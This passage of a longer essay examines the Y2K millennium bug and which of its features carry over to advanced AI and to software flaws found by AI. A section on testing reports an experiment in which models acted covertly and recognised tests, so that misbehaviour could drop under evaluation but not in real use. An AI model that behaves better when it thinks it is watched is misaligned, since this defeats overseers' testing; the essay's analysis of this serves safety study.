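Later warnings were also dismissed. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) describes one from 1986, when Ross Anderson, later a computer scientist at Cambridge, ran communications security at a British bank. The bank was installing a new accounting package, and his boss noticed that it used two-digit years. 180-day deposits would go wrong 180 days before the millennium, then 90-day deposits, and finally current accounts. His superiors replied that the board had approved the plan and that they would tolerate no opposition. He resigned in February 1987, and the bank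 later spent a fortune on the problem.

A survey of 535 British organisations in May 1995 found that 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the fault, but only 15% of senior managers were. Only 8% of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

### How organisations repaired their systems

Organisations began by listing everything that might depend on a date. Even this was a large task, since one oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Thomas once addressed 60 IT directors from a single large British group and found that none of them felt able to rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Staff had typically changed the programs without documenting the changes, and had since left.

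The most thorough repair was to expand every year to four digits, but this had to be done in all programs and files, and in any other company's systems that shared the data. A cheaper method, called *windowing*, kept the two digits and added a rule for interpreting them. For example, a program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Windowing only postponed the problem until the end of the chosen range, and two companies that chose different ranges could misread each other's dates. Many organisations replaced their old systems. They often added new features at the same time, ran late, and cut testing short.

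Engineers could test for the fault by setting a clock forward. In 1997 the carmaker Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Thomas also reports that a Swedish nuclear utility tried this in 1998, and that the reactor's computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down.

Much of the pressure to do this work came from auditors. By 1997 most British audit firms had told their clients to make sure critical systems would keep working, or the auditors might be unable to approve the accounts. This got the attention of company boards, but some suppliers took advantage of it by refusing to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would buy replacements.

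Companies were reluctant to reveal their progress in fixing the bug. Some told Senate staff privately that they would rather pay a fine than see their share price fall. In October 1998, Congress passed a law limiting the liability of firms that shared information in good faith, and the US financial regulator pressed public companies to disclose their progress.

International coordination came late but spread quickly. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate committee's final report, says that about 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998. John Koskinen, who ran the US president's Y2K council, thought perhaps half the delegates did not know why they were there. More than 170 countries attended the next meeting, in June 1999, and by then nearly all had begun a serious national effort. A new International Y2K Cooperation Center, with money from the World Bank, helped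 governments share what they had learned.

### What the work cost

Nobody kept a common account of the spending, and estimates differ widely even for one country. The Senate committee's final report gives these figures.

| Who made the estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | about $100 billion | none given |
| International Data Corporation | $134 billion | $320 billion |
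| Gartner Group | $150–225 billion | none given |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | none given | $500 billion |

Thomas puts the worldwide cost at $300–500 billion but calls the figure "not well evidenced". The US federal government's share was more certain, at about $8.3 billion. Gartner had forecast a higher total of $600 billion, and the software analyst Capers Jones had forecast more than $1.6 trillion, including over $300 billion for lawsuits and damages.

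These totals overstate the cost of the fault itself because some of the money bought equipment that firms would have needed a few years later anyway. Repairs also became much cheaper. In 1996, consultants charged one or two dollars per line of code, and people expected the price to exceed four dollars by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, automated tools cut it to a few cents.

### Failures before and after the date

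Testing found some serious faults. The British Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired, and the US Coast Guard found errors that would have caused ships to lose steering. But most of the equipment tested was sound. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and about three of those (4%) had a fault.

Early estimates of how many embedded chips would fail proved far too high. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

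Some failures still reached the public. In the last days of December 1999, thousands of British shops could not take credit cards because their card machines checked dates four working days ahead and could not handle the year 2000. In January, $50 million in US Medicare payments arrived a day late, 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down, and a South Korean court summoned 170 people to appear in 1900. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

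The most harmful case in Thomas's lecture went unnoticed for months. In January 2000, a computer system in nine British hospitals began to get patients' dates of birth wrong. As a result, more than 150 pregnant women received incorrect Down's syndrome screening results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The error emerged only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies born with the condition.

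Thomas also lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, but this claim is doubtful. The news story he relied on is no longer online, and the Senate committee recorded only minor faults in non-safety systems at seven American plants.

The committee's own list runs to more than ten pages, but committee staff could not verify each incident or confirm that Y2K had caused it. They also thought most failures would never become known, because organisations had no reason to report a problem they had already fixed. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there.

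### Two readings of the quiet

The Senate committee concluded that the danger had been real and the spending necessary. Thomas agrees, and calls Y2K a near miss. In his view, organisations had corrected a huge number of faults, and the largest companies had protected the supply chains that everyone depended on. He concedes to the sceptics that systems depended on one another less tightly than people had feared, and that consultants, headline writers and religious sects had exaggerated the threat.

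The main sceptic, the Australian economist John Quiggin, judges in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was "unproductive or, at least, misdirected". He thinks organisations should have adopted *fix on failure*, waiting for a fault to appear and then repairing it, for all but a few critical systems that had to run continuously. Companies already dealt with most software errors this way. Designers of safety equipment had long assumed that computers would fail, so they built, for example, railway barriers that drop shut when the power goes off. An embedded system that relied on the correct date would have failed the first time someone changed its battery.

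All of these sources have a stake in the dispute. Thomas sold Y2K services, the committee had spent two years urging people to act, and Quiggin had predicted in print that the bug might never cause trouble.

Quiggin explains the overspending by the incentives managers faced, without assuming that anyone was dishonest. Managers who argued for waiting would gain little if nothing went wrong, and would be blamed, perhaps in court, if something did. Checking everything carried almost no risk for them, because if nothing went wrong, the checks would appear to have worked. He thinks these incentives also help explain why the alarm was greatest in English-speaking countries, where people could sue more easily.

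He also thinks the evidence was decisive by mid-1999. An earlier version of his article, *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004), cites Gartner's forecast that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, about 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% during the rest of that year. On those figures, 2000 would bring nearly twice as many failures as 1999. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

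This estimate is reasonable but less secure than it sounds. If three critical failures had been expected in 1999, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none ($e^{-3} \approx 0.05$, assuming independent failures). Three failures in 1999 would have implied five or six in 2000. Many organisations had also repaired their most important systems by 1999, so the lack of failures is better evidence about whether to keep spending in late 1999 than about whether the earlier spending was wasted.

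Fix on failure also requires that someone notice the failure. It works well for a cash register that stops, but the women who received wrong screening results had no way to know that anything had failed.

Even when a failure is obvious, the case for checking in advance depends on how much the failure would cost. If each of Kraft's 832 checks had cost $500, an invented figure, the company would have spent $416,000 to find about three faults, or roughly $139,000 per fault. That is worth spending to prevent a fault that could ruin a factory's output for several days, but far too much to prevent the wrong year from being printed on a report.

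The two sides are closer than they first appear. In *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years after the event, Quiggin still calls himself one of the vindicated "Pollyannas", the nickname for people who expected no disaster. But in replies to readers, he agreed that fixing systems such as GPS had been important. He objects to the rest of the effort. He recalls sitting on the board of a government body that mostly produced reports, where the recommended checks included the microwave ovens.

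### A sceptic who wrote before the date

Anderson published his assessment on 11 December 1999, before the outcome could influence him. He had been worried at first. In July 1998 he put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5%, and the chance of no measurable damage to the economy at only 20%. The possibility of chaos had helped persuade him to buy a secluded house with a wood stove and a well.

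He changed his mind after helping to oversee a survey of Cambridge University. Its more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges between them treat patients, run particle accelerators and house students much as hotels do. Each department listed its systems, decided which were critical, and tested those or asked the supplier about them.

Most of the systems were fine. Many of the faulty ones were personal computers that only needed someone to reset the date, and a heart monitor would print the wrong date on a tape that doctors did not keep. Some systems, including alarms and electronic door locks, did have to be replaced, but even these would not have caused a catastrophe. For example, someone could replace a failed electronic lock with an ordinary one in half an hour. Anderson concluded that the average small business owner who was doing nothing about the bug "appears to be acting quite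 rationally".

He also thought most of the preparation effort had been wasted, partly because people duplicated one another's work. Hospitals all over Britain wrote to the same manufacturers with the same questions and got the same evasive replies from lawyers. The government's Medical Devices Agency had declined to set up a shared source of information, saying it could not verify the claims.

Anderson's evidence is better than most because he looked at the systems themselves, but it does not show that the fault was harmless. The university's most expensive equipment, such as its scanners, would have failed without software patches, which the manufacturers supplied in time. A small firm could safely do nothing partly because its suppliers were fixing their products. Anderson also did not extend his conclusion to banks, some of which he still thought might not fix their central systems in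 time.

### Why a quiet New Year settles so little

Successful prevention leaves little visible harm, so the danger looks exaggerated afterwards. Because of this *preparedness paradox*, the Y2K outcome in well-prepared countries is almost useless for judging how serious the danger was.

The quiet New Year of 2000 is only weak evidence that the Y2K hazard was minor. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a quiet New Year was 90% if the hazard was serious and people repaired it, and 95% if the hazard was minor all along. A quiet New Year would then be only about 1.06 times as likely under the "minor" reading. Someone who began with no preference between the two readings would end up 51% confident that the hazard was minor.

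The paradox doesn't show that the danger was real, although people sometimes use it that way. As Quiggin points out, officials could credit their programmes with a quiet outcome even if it would have happened without them. To tell whether the repairs made the difference, one needs to look at places where people made few of them.

### Countries that prepared less

Before 2000, Anderson noticed that British companies were spending hundreds of millions of pounds while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic did nothing. Both groups used similar equipment, so he reasoned that they could not both be right. Quiggin's main example is Italy, whose official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. A British task force advised travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Italy had a few minor failures, such as a court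 in Bari that accidentally erased its 1999 data, but nothing like the disruption people had feared.

This is the sceptics' strongest evidence. The Senate committee itself found the mild results abroad "somewhat surprising" and suggested four reasons for them, not all of which support its view.

It first suggested that outsiders had known little about how much other countries relied on computers. That may explain the results in very poor countries, but Quiggin calls the explanation absurd for Italy, where computers were widely used. He adds that countries with older software should have had more trouble, because the oldest programs were the most likely to use two-digit years.

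Two of the committee's other reasons are that late starters did a great deal of work in the last two months of 1999, and that multinational companies had already repaired their foreign sites and pushed their host countries to prepare. Thomas gives the most detailed account of how late work could succeed. By then, suppliers had corrected their products and the new tools had made repair cheap.

Quiggin has two replies. The first is that if the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices, each country would still have had to check its own, whatever other countries had done. This is convincing for embedded systems but less so for ordinary software, where a supplier can write a correction once and send it to every customer. The second is that if waiting worked so well for Italy, Australia should have waited too. That might have been sensible for Australia alone, but if every country had waited,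 there would have been no corrections or cheap tools to borrow.

The committee's remaining reason is that emergency plans worked better than expected. Many organisations abroad switched to manual operation or kept extra staff to deal with problems as they arose. This approach is very close to Quiggin's policy of "fix on failure", so its success supports that policy even if the hazard was serious.

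It is also unclear how unprepared these countries were. The market research firm International Data Corporation estimated that Italy spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999. That is about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States, using telephone lines as a rough measure of how computerised each country was. The gap over the whole decade was probably wider, since Americans had done much of their work before 1999. Still, Italy evidently did something, and Quiggin says that it concentrated on critical systems, so it is a better test of the policy he recommends than of doing nothing.

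To extend the invented numbers to these countries, suppose an unprepared country had a 0.9 probability of a quiet New Year if the hazard was minor. If the hazard was serious, suppose the probability was 0.2 if other countries' repairs gave no protection and 0.6 if they gave some.

| Invented figures | Chance of quiet if serious | Chance of quiet if minor | Odds in favour of "minor" | Confidence in "minor", starting from 50% |
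|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared country | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.06 to 1 | 51% |
| Unprepared country, no outside help | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| Unprepared country, protected by others' repairs | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

The result depends heavily on how much outside help the unprepared countries received. Someone who began 80% sure that the hazard was serious would end up 53% confident that it was minor if they assumed no outside help, but only 27% confident if they assumed there was some. Two reasonable people could therefore agree on everything that happened in Italy and still disagree about how serious the Y2K hazard was.

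Classifying the whole fault as "serious" or "minor" is also crude. Most of the specific evidence suggests that it was serious in bank software and trivial in office equipment.

### The evaluation nobody carried out

Researchers could have narrowed the disagreement by comparing similar organisations that had done different amounts of repair. In early 1999 the Senate committee cited a survey in which more than 40% of 14 million small American businesses planned to take no action, so there were many firms to compare. A good study would have recorded what failed in each group, how long the failures took to fix and what they cost, with separate results for critical and non-critical systems. It would also have needed to account for differences in how well the firms were run.

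Quiggin found no serious evaluation of this kind. The Australian government published a 17-page report on a national effort that had cost an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, and the report did not try to weigh costs against benefits. The US president's council wrote about 30 pages, mostly on its own activities, and said it could not easily tell how many small firms had had problems. In his retrospective, Quiggin says there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the question.

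The organisations best placed to collect the evidence shut down too early to do it. The Senate committee expected minor problems to continue throughout 2000 but disbanded on 29 February, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center was due to close the next day.

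## Which features of Y2K carry over to AI

People who compare AI with Y2K may mean either of two hazards. One is advanced AI itself, which people might misuse or lose control of. The other is unrepaired flaws in ordinary software, which became a prominent hazard in 2026, when AI systems began to find flaws faster than people could repair them.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 partner organisations access so they could repair their own software first. Mogull (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos is Here*, agreed that this was a "Y2K-level moment". Two days later Dash (2026), in *Y2K 2.0*, wrote that, as with Y2K, organisations everywhere would have to update their systems at the same time, but that this time nobody knew which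 systems were faulty or when the deadline would come.

By 13 November, the number of software flaws published that year had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *'This, I'm sorry to say, is just the opening chapter'* that several large systems also failed within six days that month. Microsoft 365 was down for nearly 24 hours, the US aviation authority grounded every flight in the country for more than four hours, and customers of two large banks could not get to their money. The joke "This is the Y2K I was once promised" appears in The National's *As tech outages abound, let's not abandon landlines and physical cash* (2026).

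Seven features of Y2K help to show how far it resembles each hazard. The five questions for judging a comparison apply to each feature.

### A known deadline

Everyone responsible for a computer in 1997 knew when two-digit years would fail, so they could work backwards from that date to decide when to hire programmers. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* pointed out that three years of serious repair gave companies time to adjust their budgets, and that they could fix each system at any point in that period. Programs that handled future dates failed first, which gave early warning. One insurer sent out renewals that ran from 1996 to 1900. Two-digit years had already caused a mistake in 1992, when a class for four-year-olds in the American town of Winona invited a 104-year-old woman who had been born in "88".

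Unlike Y2K, advanced AI has no known date from which people can plan backwards. Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of general AI range from the early 2030s to about 2050, partly because forecasters define the term differently. The harm might also build up without a single moment of failure.

An unknown date changes what delay costs. Suppose, for illustration, that making AI safe takes ten years of work, and that the dangerous moment is equally likely to come at any time from the start of 2032 to the start of 2050. Work that begins in 2027 ends in 2037, so the chance that it comes too late is

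$$\frac{2037 - 2032}{2050 - 2032} = \frac{5}{18} \approx 28\%$$

Each further year of delay adds about six percentage points to the risk that the work will be late. If everyone knew that the date was 2045, delay would add no risk until 2035, and starting after that would certainly make the work late. When people do not know the date, they cannot see the last safe moment to start, and they can always tell themselves that one more year adds only a little risk.

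Officials can set a deadline themselves, as they have for the encryption upgrade, but someone then has to enforce it. Visa prepared to fine banks up to £10,000 a month until their systems could handle the year 2000. Even a bank that ignored Visa would have faced the date change, but a firm that misses an official deadline may face no consequences unless someone imposes them.

The software flaws that AI finds have no common date either. In August 2026 Jason Clinton, a security chief at Anthropic, predicted that a wave of them was a few months away and would leave too little time to patch critical infrastructure, according to Business Today's *Things will “get a lot worse”*. Each flaw usually has its own deadline, because researchers give the software maker up to 90 days to repair it before they publish, but attackers can exploit it before then.

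Y2K's known deadline therefore does not carry over to either hazard. It would begin to carry over to advanced AI if forecasts came to fall within a year or two of each other.

### A fault that testing reveals

The Y2K clock tests worked because a program could not distinguish a false date from a real one, so it behaved as it would when the real date came. Another reader of the LessWrong post thought these tests must have been the decisive factor, because people could see cheaply and quickly what would happen if they did nothing.

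An AI model can sometimes tell a test from real use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported an experiment in which they trained models not to act covertly, for example by withholding information from users. They then tested the models in artificial situations that gave them a reason to act covertly. The trained models did so much less often, but statements that the situation was probably a test also appeared more often in their written reasoning. Recognising a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, itself made covert action less likely, so some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

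An invented example shows how this could mislead testers. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and in 0.5% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 60% of tests, the testers measure a rate of

$$0.60 \times 0.5\% + 0.40 \times 5\% = 2.3\%$$

If the next version recognises 90% of tests and is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls to 0.95%. Testers would think misbehaviour had more than halved, but users would notice no difference.

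Tests work better for finding out what a model can do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) relates that, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Success in such a test shows that a model has the ability, but failure may mean either that the model lacks it or that the testers asked in the wrong way. Testing therefore carries over in part to advanced AI, since it reveals a model's abilities more reliably than it reveals how the model will behave when nobody is testing it.

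Testing ordinary software for flaws has become much easier. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Human reviewers checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and concluded that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating.

People have to do more sorting of these results than a clock test required. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. In the file transfer tool curl, Mythos reported five flaws, of which the lead developer confirmed one. (Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws.)

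Testing also carries over in part, but a scan that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a passed clock test was. If a controller ran correctly with its clock set to 2000, its owner knew most of what mattered, whereas a program that passes one scan may still contain kinds of flaws that the scan missed.

### A repair that engineers know how to make

Y2K programmers knew what a repaired program looked like. The hard part was making the change thousands of times without adding mistakes. Because the fault followed a pattern, toolmakers could automate much of the work.

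Governments were fairly confident before the end of 1999 because engineers had a plan that they knew would work. Researchers have proposed many ways to make very capable AI systems behave as intended, but they do not agree that any of them will succeed. People who worry about AI often cite this difference when sceptics accuse them of raising another false alarm like Y2K. They are right about the difference, but it counts equally against the hopeful argument that people will fix AI because they fixed Y2K.

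Y2K had a known repair, a feature that does not currently carry over to advanced AI. Developers can retrain a model that misbehaves, but in the experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, retraining made covert action rarer without eliminating it. Retraining also does not correct an identifiable line of code that an engineer can then inspect. The feature would start to carry over if researchers had a method that removed a fault from one model and worked just as well on the next, more capable one.

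Most individual software flaws can be repaired, but someone has to devise a repair for each one. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic said the number was low because the usual 90 days had not yet passed, it had probably missed some patches, and the maintainers were already overloaded. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought something about the data was "fishy" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

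More than three months later, Garrity counted 26,153 findings. Maintainers had received about a tenth of them. Anthropic's ledger listed 202 as fixed and its dashboard listed 421, so maintainers had fixed fewer than 2% of the total by either count. By then, the 90 days had passed for everything Anthropic had reported in May, so overload is the better explanation.

Writing a patch is also only part of the work. Mogull argues that "fix the code" is different from "fix the problem", because tens of thousands of organisations cannot install patches quickly enough or do not know what software they run. Some devices, such as old home routers, will never receive a patch. Y2K had a known repair, and this feature carries over in part to these flaws, since repairs exist but the work is slower and harder to automate.

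### Owners who gain from their own repairs

A bank that repaired its computers in 1999 kept its own business running, so it gained even if its rivals did nothing. To use invented figures, a bank that spent 10 units of money to prevent an expected loss of 50 came out 40 ahead, so it had reason to make the repair even if it cared about no one else.

The developer of an advanced AI system faces a different calculation when the danger is to everybody. Suppose that delaying a model to make it safer costs the developer 10 in lost business and reduces expected harm to the world by 50, of which the developer would have suffered 1. The world gains 40 overall, but the developer loses 9. A rival may also release its model sooner and take the lost business, in which case the delay protects fewer people.

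Developers gain from removing faults that annoy their customers, so the incentive that drove Y2K repairs also applies to a chatbot that often gives wrong answers. It is weakest for rare disasters that mostly harm people who are not customers. Developers paused some of their work in 2026 despite competition, but Dash considers it luck that the company furthest ahead in finding software flaws was a relatively careful one. He expects most of its American rivals to be far more reckless, though he cites no evidence about their plans.

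Noonan objects to treating competition as an excuse. She reports computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that competition between nations will keep people from stopping AI, and calls this kind of argument "more a rationale than a thought". She asks whether Americans would hunt children for sport if China did. Her example shows that competition cannot justify a harmful act. But the comparison with Y2K depends on competitors acting safely out of self-interest, and her example does not show that they will.

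The incentives for repairing ordinary software lie somewhere between these cases. Companies used another Anthropic model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic thinks they were quick largely because they were fixing their own code. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. But volunteers maintain much of the code that companies share. They do the repairs while others get most of the benefit, and some of them asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

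Owners who would gain from repairs may also postpone them. In AFP's *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says companies have had an incentive to keep old software as long as possible because its risks do not appear in their accounts. Computer Weekly reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to bring a "forced correction" of this neglect.

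Even a company that wants to act may fail to do so. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) describes technicians who have to install security patches, finish older projects and deliver new AI products at the same time, without being told which comes first. At many British companies, pressure from auditors made Y2K work the priority.

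Y2K's incentive to repair partly carries over to both hazards. For advanced AI, it would carry over more fully if developers had to pay for most of the harm their systems could cause, because caution would then be in their own interest.

### A hazard that does not respond to countermeasures

The Y2K fault did not change in response to repairs, so each repair brought the work closer to completion. The LessWrong post contrasts this with COVID, noting that no equivalent of the Delta variant brought the problems back after a bank sent its consultants home.

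The Y2K bug did not adapt to attempts to fix it, and this feature carries over only partly to advanced AI. Some AI accidents would be similar, such as faulty software disrupting a power grid. Misuse is different, because people who want to do harm look for another method when a developer blocks the first. Loss of control may be different too, if training a model against bad conduct also makes it better at recognising tests.

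Attackers who exploit software flaws respond to repairs. They can learn from a published patch what was wrong with the old version. A security analyst quoted in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* warns that language models have greatly reduced the time attackers need to use that information. An owner who has not yet installed a patch may be in more danger after its release than before.

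This makes careful testing expensive in a way that it was not for Y2K. A bank in 1998 could test a repair for six months without any harm from the fault in the meantime, but a company in 2026 remains open to attack while it tests. Daniel illustrates the choice with a 1% chance that a patch breaks something and an attack that would cost $50 million. Suppose in addition that a broken system would cost $5 million, and that a week of testing would leave a 0.1% chance of the attack. The expected cost is then the same whether the company installs the patch untested or waits:

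$$0.01 \times \$5\text{ million} = 0.001 \times \$50\text{ million} = \$50{,}000$$

If the attack were any more likely, the company would do better to install the patch immediately and accept the risk of breaking something. With Y2K, waiting did almost no harm until late 1999.

The outages of November 2026 are weak evidence that many companies were rushing their repairs, although they fit that explanation. Microsoft traced its failure to a bug in a July update, and Apple blamed a faulty internal update for its own. But the aviation failure began when a contractor was replacing copper wiring with fibre, which has no obvious connection with flaws that AI found. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence whatsoever" that the disruptions were connected.

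It is also unclear how much more successful attackers have become. VulnCheck found that the median time between the publication of a flaw and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Daniel says that attackers have historically exploited 5% or 6% of flaws, and he sees no sign that this share has increased. If the share had stayed the same while the number of flaws doubled, the number of exploited flaws would also have doubled. But Lichtenberg cites a recount of the public records in which the number of flaws flagged for urgent repair had not grown much, so the share may well have fallen. The records do not show which flaws AI found.

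Older defences have helped. Mythos Preview found flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, but after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them remotely. Mogull credits years of unglamorous work on extra layers of protection. The Y2K hazard did not respond to owners, and although that feature does not carry over to software flaws, owners can still limit the damage.

### A definite end

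Once a program had handled both New Year and 29 February 2000 correctly, its owner could usually consider the job finished, although many companies had only postponed the problem by 20 years.

Y2K's definite end does not carry over to advanced AI. No comparable event would show a developer that the work was over. Each new model may have abilities that the previous one lacked, so a good safety record for one model is only partial evidence about the next.

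People disagree about how long the flood of software flaws will last. Clinton has asked the technology industry to hold on for about 18 months. Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, expects "a couple years" in which every week will feel like a crisis. In early November Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs that the flood of patches had already peaked. The public count of flaws published in October 2026 was nearly four times the count for October 2025, which gives little support for a peak so far.

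There is good reason to expect the numbers to fall eventually. Daniel expects companies to use the same AI tools on new software before releasing it, while old software gradually disappears. Clinton expects those tools to become much cheaper.

How soon the flaws run out also depends on how much the tools for finding them improve. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. Some of the 271 may have been introduced after version 148, but the earlier search probably missed many. If a much stronger model searched the same code and found only a handful, that would be good evidence that few flaws remained. For now, Y2K's definite end carries over partly to software flaws.

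### Hidden dependence on shared systems

*New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) draws a lesson from how the Y2K problem arose, and this lesson does not depend on a deadline or a repair. The 1968 federal standard that encouraged two-digit years also allowed four digits when the information covered more than one century, and a similar American standard of 1971 also had qualifications. But two-digit years saved money and became normal practice, and power, water, telephone and banking systems came to depend on computers that used them. In 1996, witnesses at the first US House hearing on Y2K called it an "infrastructure issue".

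Loeb argues that organisations are now building AI into finance, telecommunications, and the oil and gas industries for the same reasons they adopted computers, which were efficiency and cost. As with computers in 1999, even people who refuse to use AI may come to depend on it. Loeb suspects that fears about the end of the world distract people from the danger of this dependence.

The mechanism carries over well. A cheap component spreads, other people build on it, and they discover how much they depend on it only when it fails. This happened with ordinary software in October 2026, after researchers found flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Reuters reports that some operators of government websites in Europe and elsewhere took the sites offline because they doubted they could patch them before hackers got in. In Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding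 Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*, the co-founder of an accounting software company compares the code a company writes to the top layer of a cake, with layers of open-source software underneath.

Failures can also spread through links that nobody planned. When the US aviation authority grounded all flights in November, stranded passengers overloaded some mobile phone networks, and The National notes that this also disrupted service in residential areas. Payphones and landlines would once have carried many of those calls.

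There is less evidence about dependence on AI itself. None of these failures occurred because an AI system stopped working. Loeb shows that AI is spreading through infrastructure, but not how many services would fail without it. Y2K also gives some reason for caution, because computer systems turned out to depend on one another less tightly than people feared.

Even so, many organisations that use the same AI model would share its faults. Y2K forced organisations to list their date-dependent systems, but nothing has yet forced them to list where they depend on an AI model. Hidden dependence therefore carries over to both hazards, though nobody knows how severe it is for AI. If a widely used model failed for several days and hardly anyone but its direct users noticed, that would be evidence against this conclusion.

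Loeb's concern about distraction is a separate matter. Dependence on AI can be dangerous whether or not people could also lose control of it, and Loeb accepts that no one can tell from Y2K whether AI will end the world.

### Hopeful and sceptical uses of Y2K

The LessWrong post presents Y2K as an example of international coordination that humanity should hope to repeat in the race to build human-level AI. It gives humanity an F for its response to COVID but praises the international Y2K centre for recommending sound countermeasures. The reasons it suggests for the success include that the hazard did not adapt, that it had a definite end, and that people could test a system by changing its date. Advanced AI has no definite end in sight and shares the other two features only in part, so the post's own explanation is a reason to doubt that the success will be repeated.

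Y2K still offers the more modest lesson that governments and companies can share technical knowledge quickly when they all want the same repair. Even that kind of cooperation may be harder now. According to The National, misinformation on social media makes a consensus like that of the late 1990s difficult to reach, and Dash argues that the United States has gutted much of the government expertise it would need.

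Sceptics use Y2K to suggest that AI is another false alarm, and part of their case carries over. Some suppliers did exploit the millennium bug, and Schneier calls Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" for Anthropic. The gap between Claude's severity ratings and the maintainers' also resembles the error in early estimates of faulty chips, although those estimates were off by a far larger factor. People have good reason to discount a seller's claims about a danger, but that does not mean the danger is small.

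The sceptics' preferred policy for Y2K, fix on failure, carries over less well, because it works only if people notice the failure and can reverse the damage. Many AI accidents may meet those conditions, but loss of control and the theft of private data do not.

Sceptics also complain that AI researchers keep predicting disasters that do not happen. Defenders of the warnings answer that people often misread calls for regulation as predictions. Someone can support a precaution against an unlikely harm without claiming that the harm will otherwise occur, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. This is a fair answer, but a warning about AI that names no date may never be clearly proved wrong, whereas the prediction that planes would fall from the sky on 1 January 2000 was plainly wrong by the next morning.

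| Feature of Y2K | Advanced AI | Software flaws that AI finds |
|---|---|---|
| Known deadline | Does not transfer | Does not transfer |
| Fault that testing reveals | Transfers in part (abilities more than conduct) | Transfers in part (cannot show that no flaws remain) |
| Known repair | Does not transfer | Transfers in part (a new patch for each flaw) |
| Owners who gain from their own repairs | Transfers in part (weakest for rare disasters) | Transfers in part (weakest for volunteers) |
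| Hazard that does not respond to countermeasures | Transfers in part (accidents) | Does not transfer |
| Definite end | Does not transfer | Transfers in part (numbers may fall) |
| Hidden dependence on shared systems | Transfers (severity unknown) | Transfers |

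## Whether nuclear controls and deterrence would work for AI

Nearly every government wanted the Y2K bug repaired, so it offers little guidance on how rival governments could restrain one another. People who worry about a race to build AI usually look to nuclear weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and other writers have adapted Cold War deterrence to AI. Either approach could suit AI even if the other did not, because they serve different purposes. Inspection helps keep nuclear material out of weapons, whereas deterrence gives governments that already have weapons a reason not to use them.

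Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They address four problems:

- the early years of a powerful technology, such as the period before 1945 when physicists knew that a bomb was possible but nobody had built one
- rivalry and security among states
- international institutions and agreements
- safety regulation within a single country

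Critics of such works object that the two technologies differ too much. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and people disagree about its dangers. Hatz accepts that the differences are large but finds three uses for the comparison that do not require close similarity. Nuclear theory provides terms for describing strategic rivalry, including how rivalry over AI is different. Nuclear history contains failures to avoid. It also widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss, because between 1944 and 1951 serious figures proposed that nations hand over their dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation.

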